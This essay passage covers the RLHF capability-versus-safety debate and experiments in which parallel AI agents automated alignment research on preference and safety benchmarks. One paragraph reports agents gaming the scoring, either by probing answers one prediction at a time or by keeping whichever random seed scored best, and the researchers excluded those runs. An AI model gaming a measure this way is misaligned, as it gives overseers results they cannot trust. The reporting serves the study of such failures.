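Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly because they wanted AI systems to learn goals that people find hard to write down. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without being given a formula for a good one. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT,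 which it trained in much the same way, that November, and the release set off a rush of investment in AI.

Critics see this as safety research that mainly advanced capability, because it turned language models into products and drew money and competitors into the field. Consistent with that view, *Safetywashing* found a correlation of 0.79 between capability and scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences. People prefer competent answers, so training on their preferences partly rewards competence.

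Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that researchers needed to try the simplest method that might work before they could make much progress on harder problems. He also thought that companies would soon have found some other way to make language models useful, so holding the method back would have gained little time and made later progress more abrupt. The method has also helped with safety, since developers use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened without it, which is very hard to establish.

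The deadline calculation shows what such a step would have to achieve to be worthwhile. If ten years remain, an open-ended search at the constant rate has a 26% chance of success. If a by-product cuts the time to five years, the chance falls to 14%. The same step would also have to double the speed of alignment research to bring the chance back to 26%.

Human feedback came from people who had safety in mind, so having a goal doesn't prevent unwanted by-products. But researchers with a goal can at least skip steps that seem unlikely to help safety more than capability, which pure novelty search can't do because it selects steps only for being new.

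Stanley and Lehman's argument implies that people will often misjudge whether research will make models more capable and leave less time to solve alignment, because they can't foresee where a step will lead. If so, the risk is hard to manage, and it counts against exploring everything that looks interesting. Open-ended exploration is easier to defend in areas that seem unlikely to make models more capable, such as methods for finding hidden flaws. The maze experiment doesn't show how to handle this risk, because nothing a robot did could shorten the time available for the search.

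### Cheap trials

Lehman and Stanley could breed from unpromising robots because each test took only a short simulation. A person may need months to test one idea in alignment, so it is harder to justify pursuing ideas that look bad. AI agents have begun to shorten that time for some problems.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days and shared their findings. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 55 such searches.

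When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from, the group improved faster and finished higher than a group without assigned directions. Agents in the second group soon converged on a few ideas, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. The agents also succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues suggest that, if only results matter, it is debatable whether research needs good taste or just diversity.

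These results support Lehman and Stanley's case for keeping many approaches alive, but the agents still had an objective. They could see their scores throughout and tried to raise them, so the experiment is closer to quality diversity than to pure novelty search. Wen and colleagues also think agents have an advantage over evolutionary search that uses only the final score. An agent can read the records of a failed run, find that a setting was wrong and try again, whereas evolutionary search might discard the whole idea.

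Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tested each one on a small model using several safety benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly less capable.

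The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem, and did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. That comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

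Trials that are easy to run make a search broader, but they also create more chances to exploit a flawed measure. In the first experiment, some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others trained many versions of a model with different random settings and kept whichever happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

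Honest improvements can be misleading too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the same study, compares methods from different parts of the ranking by auditing the models they produced. Almost all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, with little more at the top. On deception, one method with a slightly positive benchmark score made the model worse in the audit than it had been with no training.

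Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks could measure. They contrast these with tasks such as getting a model to report what it knows, where people have to judge the results and may miss errors. Human review can make the search expensive for such tasks even when the agents are cheap. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results that can't be scored automatically, and an expert needs eight hours to assess each one. At $150 an hour, the assessment costs $1.2 million, on top of any cost of running the agents.

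AI agents have therefore made broad search practical for the part of alignment research where people can already measure success. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They also hope that a general way to train strong models under weak supervision would let AI systems take on research that people can't score. They tried one of the agents' methods, which corrects the weak model's labels, on a production model. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they had not found the best way to apply it.
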